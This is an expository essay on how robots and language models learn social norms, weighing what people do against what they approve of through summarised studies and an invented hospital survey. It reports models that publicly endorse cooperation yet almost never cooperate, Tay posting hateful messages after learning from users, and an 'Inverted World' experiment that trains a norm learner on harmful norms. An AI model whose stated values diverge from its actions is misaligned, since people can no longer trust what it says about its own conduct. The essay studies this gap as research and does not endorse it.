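The researchers then asked the model for the average, the ideal and a sample of familiar quantities from ten areas of life. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 quantities, compared with about 222 expected by chance. The averages here came from the model itself, so the result doesn't show whether they were correct.

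A model's ideal may also differ from the community's. In an early version of the experiment, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 of 40 quantities, while people did so for only one. For example, GPT-4 put the ideal share of high school students who drink at zero, while people put it at about 14%. Across these quantities, the size and direction of the model's shift had practically no correlation with people's. A robot's designer could not infer the local injunctive norm from a model's answer, even if she knew that the answer leaned toward an ideal.

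A language model may be able to state how answers are distributed in a population, yet fail to reproduce that distribution when asked for one answer at a time. A later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Someone who asks a model to play 100 customers may therefore learn less about customers' habits than someone who asks once for the percentages.

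*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found a similar lean in predictions of how bystanders react when someone breaks a norm. Models predicted more intervention than people do. When asked for the ideal reaction, they shifted further, from gossip to confronting the offender. The models evidently treated the two questions differently, but their predictions were already too confrontational. Such predictions could mislead a robot that looks for disapproval as evidence of a rule, because a robot that expects people to speak up may take their silence as permission.

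### How training for approval affects predictions

Developers train a *base model* to predict text, then usually train it further to give answers that people approve of, which makes it an *aligned model*. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested which kind of model better predicts what people do. They compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. For each decision, they compared the probabilities the model gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" with the person's choice.

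The base model predicted better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The advantage remained when both models received the same plain text, and when the prompt explicitly told them to predict what a human would do. With that prompt, base models predicted better in 105 comparisons and aligned models in 3.

There were clear exceptions.

| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
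|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models also did better in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, but fell behind from the second round onward. Shapira and colleagues think people's first moves are closer to textbook behavior, while later moves depend on trust, retaliation and what has happened so far. The exceptions make it unlikely that alignment made the models worse at everything.

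One explanation has a mathematical form. In theory, the usual kind of alignment training changes the probability *p*(*x*) of an answer *x* in proportion to

*p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

where *r*(*x*) is the approval the answer receives and *β* controls how closely the model must stay to its original probabilities. Suppose a base model gives a 40% probability that a customer will clear her table. If raters score that answer one point higher than "she leaves it", and *β* is 0.5, its weight is multiplied by about 7.4, and its probability rises to 83%. No customer has changed her behavior.

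The example assumes that raters reward an answer because they like the behavior it mentions. They might instead reward accuracy, and approve of a model that correctly says most customers leave their cups behind. The effect on factual questions about norms depends on what the raters rewarded, which cannot be determined from the games.

"Normative" also has a wider meaning in this research than "injunctive". In the games played once, aligned models came closer to the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Equilibrium play can be selfish behavior that nobody approves of. The people in the longer games were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, so the results may not apply exactly to a coffee shop. The comparison used only models with publicly available weights, because developers of closed models rarely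 release the base versions.

### When a model hears what a community believes

A robot could give a language model the community's views instead of relying on the model's own idea of the norm. In November 2026, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart tested how three models use such information (*Exploit or conform?*, 2026). They told each model what percentage of a community believed it was good to cooperate in a game, and asked it 1,000 times at each percentage what the user should do.

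In the *Snowdrift game*, both players receive $3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs $1.50, which they split if both cooperate. A player who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p* can expect 1.5 + 0.75*p* dollars from cooperating and 3*p* from refusing. These are equal when *p* = 2/3. Above that, refusing pays better, because the other player will probably cooperate.

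Given only the rules of the game and the community's beliefs, all three models largely stopped recommending cooperation when about 67% of the community believed it was good. This is what one would expect if the models had treated "67% believe it is good" as "67% will do it", or in Bicchieri's terms, had turned information about normative beliefs into an empirical expectation. People often fail to do what they think is good, so the first does not imply the second.

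The researchers then added to the prompt that the user cared about money, conforming to the community and acting consistently with her stated beliefs. With this addition, cooperation generally rose as more of the community believed in it. This was expected because the prompt asked the models to consider conformity, but it shows that a statement about what people approve of does not specify how a model should use it.

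The models' actions could also differ from the beliefs they expressed. Klingborg and colleagues had them play a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where a player always scores higher by refusing to cooperate, and asked them to choose both an action and a belief to express in public. As community support grew, the models increasingly endorsed cooperation but almost never cooperated, even when the prompt mentioned conformity. A designer who wants to know whether a robot will follow a norm therefore has to test its actions as well as the beliefs it expresses.

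### Asking about behavior and getting approval

The evidence suggests that a robot relying on a language model can mistake a rule for a description of what people do. A robot that learns by watching makes the reverse error. In a café where customers ought to clear their tables but only four in ten do, a robot that watches them may conclude that nobody has to. A robot that asks a language model what customers do may get the answer that they clear their tables, and so plan too few rounds to collect cups.

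No experiment described here tested that café question, but the glubbing results suggest that its wording matters. "What does a customer do after finishing her coffee?" prompts the model to give one answer, which may be biased toward good manners. "What percentage of customers clear their tables?" at least asks for the quantity the robot needs. A designer can also ask what percentage would object to someone who didn't, and store the two answers in separate slots, marked as a model's estimates.

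Watching customers can then correct the first figure, but it would be a poor way to correct the second, because the newcomers studied by Wynn and colleagues readily copied quirks that nobody enforced. The robot's owner can correct the second figure by asking the customers, or by stating the café's rule if it has one.

Language models seem able to follow a stated rule even when it departs from custom. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of language models that control a household robot, reversed the house rules in 11 episodes. Models that had passed under the original rules also passed under the reversed rules in 56 of 57 cases. The sample left out models that had failed under the original rules, so the result shows only that passing under those rules seldom depended on guessing what households usually want.

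## What a robot should do when practice and approval conflict

A robot with accurate figures for both kinds of norm must still decide which to follow when they conflict, and the choice can reverse its behavior.

### An invented survey of a waiting area

Suppose a hospital wants to let patients bring a humanoid robot that sits beside them in the waiting area and runs errands. The hospital asks 100 people who use the waiting area two questions about each of four actions: how many visitors out of ten do it when the occasion arises, and whether people there demand it, forbid it or do neither. All the numbers in the table are invented.

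| Action | Visitors out of ten who do it (average answer) | "People demand it" | "People forbid it" | "People leave it open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing at the desk | 9.2 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Making phone calls | 7.1 | 1 | 82 | 17 |
| Taking a magazine to read | 6.4 | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| Giving up a seat to someone who can hardly stand | 2.3 | 91 | 1 | 8 |

The first column of numbers shows only what respondents believe about other visitors, but assume for now that they are right. A designer could then give the robot one of three rules:

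- *Frequency rule.* Do what more than half of visitors do, and avoid what fewer than half do.
- *Demand rule.* Do what more than half of respondents say people demand, avoid what more than half say people forbid, and treat everything else as optional.
- *Rule requiring both.* Treat a demand or a ban as binding only if more than half of visitors also comply with it.

| Action | Frequency rule | Demand rule | Rule requiring both |
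|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Queues | Queues | Queues |
| Phone calls | Makes calls | Makes no calls | Optional |
| Magazine | Takes one | Optional | Optional |
| Giving up a seat | Stays seated | Stands up | Optional |

Under the frequency rule, the robot talks on the phone, picks up a magazine, and stays seated while a man on crutches leans against the wall. Under the rule requiring both practice and approval, it still has no duty to give him its seat, although 91 of 100 respondents say that people demand this. It may also make phone calls, because only 29% of visitors comply with the ban on them.

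These results depend on where the designer sets the cutoff for compliance. If 20% were enough, giving up a seat and refraining from calls would both be binding. Malle and colleagues also define a norm as requiring both practice and approval, but they do not specify a cutoff.

A robot still has to decide whether to perform an action that is labelled optional. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* describes two defaults for actions that nobody has mentioned. The robot can assume that an action is forbidden until someone permits it, which the paper recommends for sensitive acts such as sharing certain personal information. Or it can assume that the action is permitted until someone forbids it, which suits simple acts such as walking or sitting. A phone call could need the first default if the robot is reading out test results and the second if it is ordering lunch.

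The demand rule might not make the robot give up its seat either. In that paper's planning system, norms only rule actions out. An obligation makes an act permissible once the agent has some other reason to propose it, but never prompts the agent to act. A robot with this system could store "give up your seat" as obligatory and stay seated, unless its designer had also given it the goal of helping people.

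### Dead rules and broken rules

Requiring both demand and compliance is useful when people still state a rule but no longer follow or enforce it. Suppose an old hospital sign tells visitors to switch off their phones. Most respondents repeat this rule when the hospital surveys them, although every phone in the room is on and nobody minds. A robot using the demand rule would shut down its wireless connection and might miss a message from the patient's doctor. A robot that also required compliance would ignore the sign.

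A rule that people no longer care about can have the same survey figures as one they care about but often break. Visitors may care a good deal about giving up seats and still fail to do it because they are tired or haven't looked up from their phones. Those lapses don't justify a robot staying seated too.

Gaus (2014) describes a more extreme example of a norm without compliance in his review of *Explaining Norms*, a philosophy book by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood. They imagine that all Moldovans think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, know that the others agree, and feel guilty about doing it. Yet they all do it, each believing that the others don't. Brennan et al. conclude that the Moldovans have a norm against it, so compliance cannot be part of what makes something a norm.

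In this case, the robot's decision also depends on the source of its compliance figure. The swimmers would tell a survey that hardly anybody breaks the rule, so a robot that relied on their estimates would keep it, while a robot that detected violations with a sensor in the water would delete it.

Gaus is not persuaded by the example. He thinks it is acceptable for a definition to miss such odd cases if it explains behavior well, as he believes Bicchieri's does. That is a reasonable standard for a social scientist, but a designer uses the definition to choose the robot's conduct, and being able to predict that people will break a rule does not justify breaking it.

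A better argument for requiring both is that low compliance casts doubt on the stated demand. If 91 respondents say that people insist on visitors giving up their seats, yet fewer than one visitor in four does so, the respondents may have been describing the manners they would like people to have. This is a good reason to investigate the seat rule, but not to delete it. The hospital could ask respondents what would happen to a visitor who stayed seated. The rule is still in force if they expect dirty looks, but probably not if they expect no reaction, as with the sign about phones.

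### A robot stricter than anyone around it

The demand rule handles all four actions correctly by the respondents' own standards, but it can still make the robot a nuisance. Although seven visitors in ten make calls, the robot tells its patient that it can't ring her daughter. If it also asks the other visitors to hang up, it may be the only one enforcing the ban.

One remedy is to separate the robot's own conduct from its treatment of other people. A norm can apply to the robot without giving it authority over visitors. A robot that ignored every command containing a swear word would force its users to follow somebody else's idea of good manners. Reminding visitors about their calls would be a milder way of imposing a norm on them. The hospital should decide separately whether the robot may make calls and whether it should remind visitors about theirs.

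A strict standard is also easier to justify for a robot than for a person. People stay seated because they are in pain or too shy to offer their seat, but neither reason applies to a robot that can stand all day. The robot can also walk into the corridor to make a call. Regulators may also hold machines to rules that people routinely ignore, as they did with Tesla's rolling stops.

Strictness is harder to defend when it could harm someone else. Suppose the patient is confused, cannot safely be left alone, and needs her daughter to tell the doctor which medicines she takes. Under the penalty system that Malle and colleagues propose, the robot could break a mild ban on calls to meet a more important demand. But it would have to know how strongly people forbid calls, which the survey didn't measure. The figure of 82 doesn't show this, since 82 people can agree that a rule exists while thinking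 it hardly matters.

*The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* (Lovett, 2025) discusses the philosopher Laura Valentini's explanation of why other people's approval should bind anyone. On her account, people who accept a norm firmly intend that everyone follow it, and we should respect such commitments if they are morally permissible, genuinely their own and not too burdensome for us. This would be a reason to do what people approve of even where practice falls short of it.

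Lovett objects that other people's intentions do not generally create obligations. If everyone in France were committed to Londoners playing rock-paper-scissors for places on the bus, Londoners would have no duty to play. Survey respondents who have never sat in the hospital's waiting area are in much the same position as the French, no matter how strongly they approve or disapprove of phone calls there.

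### Which side of the corridor to use

In some situations the robot should do what others do. Suppose nine in ten people in a hospital corridor walk on the left, although most of them would say that people should keep right. A robot that keeps right will be in the way of nine in ten oncoming people, instead of one in ten if it keeps left.

The philosopher David Lewis called a regularity of this kind a *convention*. Southwood and Eriksson (2011) quote his conditions in *Norms and Conventions*. Almost everyone conforms, expects almost everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about who does what. Almost everyone also wants any further person to conform as long as nearly all the others do, and would have wanted people to follow some alternative if that had been the general practice. All of this is common knowledge in the group.

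Southwood and Eriksson relax some of these conditions, but they agree that a convention cannot exist unless people generally follow it. They think norms do not depend on behavior in this way, because norms serve to make people accountable to one another rather than to help them coordinate, as conventions do. If everyone started keeping right in the corridor, the convention of keeping left would no longer exist. But the norm about seats could survive even if everyone in the room stayed seated, as long as they still accepted that they ought to stand up.

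Few situations in a hospital are purely about coordination, however. The hospital may want people to keep right so that staff can push beds along the left. People who habitually walk on the left then get in the way of the beds, and a robot that joins them makes things worse. Before letting a robot copy a practice, a designer should ask whether anyone, including people outside the corridor, would be worse off under one arrangement than the other. If nobody would, the robot can safely follow the majority.

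Driving on the right is a convention too, but stopping at a red light doesn't have to be. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless says he might wait at a red light even when he could safely drive through, out of respect for other drivers' judgment that running it is wrong. A robot car can learn which side to drive on by watching traffic, but copying other drivers is a poor way to learn what to do at red lights, as it was with stop signs.

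### Whether other people's failures excuse a robot

Bicchieri's theory seems to offer a more general reason to take practice into account, because under it people's willingness to follow a social norm depends on whether they expect others to follow it. Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game supported this. But the theory and the experiment are about how people behave. A robot's willingness to follow a norm doesn't depend on what it expects others to do unless a designer builds it that way, so the designer needs to know whether people have a good reason for this condition and whether that reason applies to a machine.

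One possible reason is fairness. Gaus quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who held that it is rational for people to act on principles of justice only if they assume that most others do so too. On this view, someone whose neighbors all ignore property rights has no duty to respect theirs. Gaus contrasts this with the duty to oppose slavery, which a person can regard as binding even if everyone else in her society accepts slavery.

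A robot presumably loses nothing when others take advantage of it, but the person it works for may. Lovett notes that Londoners queue for crowded buses and Romans don't, and doubts that the Romans are doing anything wrong. A robot that insisted on queueing in Rome would make its owner miss one bus after another.

Lovett explains the moral force of social norms by duties that a group has collectively, with each person doing their fair share by following the norm. For robots, this suggests asking whether complying does any good when other people don't. Trying to queue in a pushing crowd achieves nothing, because there is no queue to join. Giving up a seat helps the person who takes it, however many others stay seated. Staying off the phone falls in between, since one fewer caller makes a noisy room only slightly quieter.

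So low compliance can excuse a robot from queueing, but it is a poor reason for a robot not to give up its seat. If the compliance figures are the same, the two cases get the same answer under the frequency rule and under the rule requiring both. The demand rule ignores the figures, so if Romans told a survey that they wanted people to queue, the robot would queue and be left at the Roman bus stop.

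### When practice and approval are both wrong

Sometimes practice and approval agree and the robot still should not follow them. Lawless repeats an example of Bicchieri's about new mothers in Sierra Leone. A mother may have learned that colostrum, the first milk after birth, is good for her baby but still not feed it to the child, because other mothers don't and her mother-in-law disapproves. A survey there would find no conflict between the two kinds of norm, and a nursing robot following any of the three rules would withhold good advice.

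Robot ethicists have warned that a majority can support an unjust norm, as white Americans did for much of the history of racial segregation. A robot that learned from their answers would have helped to enforce it. Pluralistic ignorance can help such a norm persist. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans tended to overestimate other white people's support for strict segregation of neighborhoods. A robot that acted on these estimates would have seemed to confirm them.

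Harmful habits can also outlast people's belief in them. Staff who want equal treatment for women may suggest, without thinking, that a robot that gives orders should have a male voice. A harmless norm can also quickly become dangerous. When Covid-19 arrived, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks, but a robot using the previous year's list of norms would have kept offering handshakes.

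In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a machine's most basic moral rules should not depend at all on what people tell it. The paper's warning example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Tay was posting hateful messages within hours, and Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson does not apply this argument to conventions, such as wearing suits to meetings, which a machine can learn only from others because nobody could work them out from first principles.

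In the 2025 thesis, Olson sets out the argument more fully, with an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever people tell him. His friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and by an astonishing coincidence it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't *know* that the moon is made of cheese, because he would have believed his friends just as readily if they had been wrong. A robot that learns all its norms from people is in Joe's position:

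1. It believes whatever its teachers say about right and wrong.
2. They could easily have said something different, because they were tired, joking or malicious.
3. It would then have believed, falsely, that harming people is permissible.
4. So if it correctly believes that harming people is wrong, it is only lucky.

Joe could examine the moon, but according to Olson, a robot cannot check a moral rule this way, because no sensor detects that harm is wrong. It can only justify one rule by a more basic one, and this chain of justification has to end somewhere. Olson therefore wants designers to build in a few moral axioms that no amount of testimony can overturn.

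Olson and Forbus (2023) tested the idea in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. They gave a norm-learning system five moral axioms, made up of four prohibitions (on harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources) and a duty to help others. They then taught it the norms of an "Inverted World", in which hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory. The table shows how often the system, with and without the axioms, gave the answer the researchers wanted, which was to reject what it had learned in moral cases and accept it for conventions.

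| Cases | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral duties to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked the harmful lessons about prohibitions without preventing the system from learning local customs. The system rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm. However, the test somewhat favored the axioms. Where earlier studies disagreed on whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus relabeled it to match the axioms. They also added concepts by hand when the system lacked those an axiom required.

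The system can conclude that kicking a dog is wrong because a ban on all harm covers every particular kind of harm. It fails with duties because a general duty to help does not make every kind of help obligatory, so somebody has to judge who needs help and how much. Giving up a seat in the waiting area is such a duty. If visitors taught the robot that nobody has to stand up for a man on crutches, these axioms would probably not protect him.

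The philosophical argument also has a weak point, because the axioms come from people too. Olson raises this objection in the 2022 paper. Building in axioms gives the programmers' opinions a higher status than everyone else's, and a different programmer could easily have chosen different ones. By the argument's own test, a robot with correct axioms therefore also seems merely lucky. Olson replies that the axioms should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society. The thesis also assumes that objective moral truths exist, and readers who doubt that will not accept the third step.

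The practical case for axioms doesn't depend on either claim. Programmers can choose a few basic prohibitions carefully and publish them for others to criticize, and strangers cannot then persuade the robot to abandon them. These prohibitions would not help much with queueing or magazines, where the robot still needs to learn what people in the room do and want.

### Correcting the survey

Malle and colleagues can reply to many of these objections that they meant a survey to supply only a starting list of norms, which other sources and people's feedback then correct. The robot could also be required to consult a supervisor before it trades some norms off against others.

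These corrections catch different mistakes. The law can settle a case like the rolling stop. Medical experts can overrule a community that is wrong about colostrum. Visitors can point out a local rule that the survey missed.

Each source can also be wrong. Segregation was the law in much of the United States. Experts can be overbearing, for example by having a robot order patients to lose weight without asking whether they want advice. People who give feedback will tend to share the survey respondents' blind spots if they come from the same community. Grandmothers who disapproved of colostrum, for example, would wrongly correct a robot that recommended it. The people who review the list are more likely to notice a harmful norm if some of them do not already live by it.

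Malle and colleagues also suggest that the robot look for inconsistencies in the feedback from all its teachers and ask about them, which might lead people to discuss contradictions in their own norms. In the waiting area, the robot's software could report that 91 of 100 people think visitors must give up their seats but that fewer than a quarter of visitors do. The staff might then put up a sign or buy more chairs.
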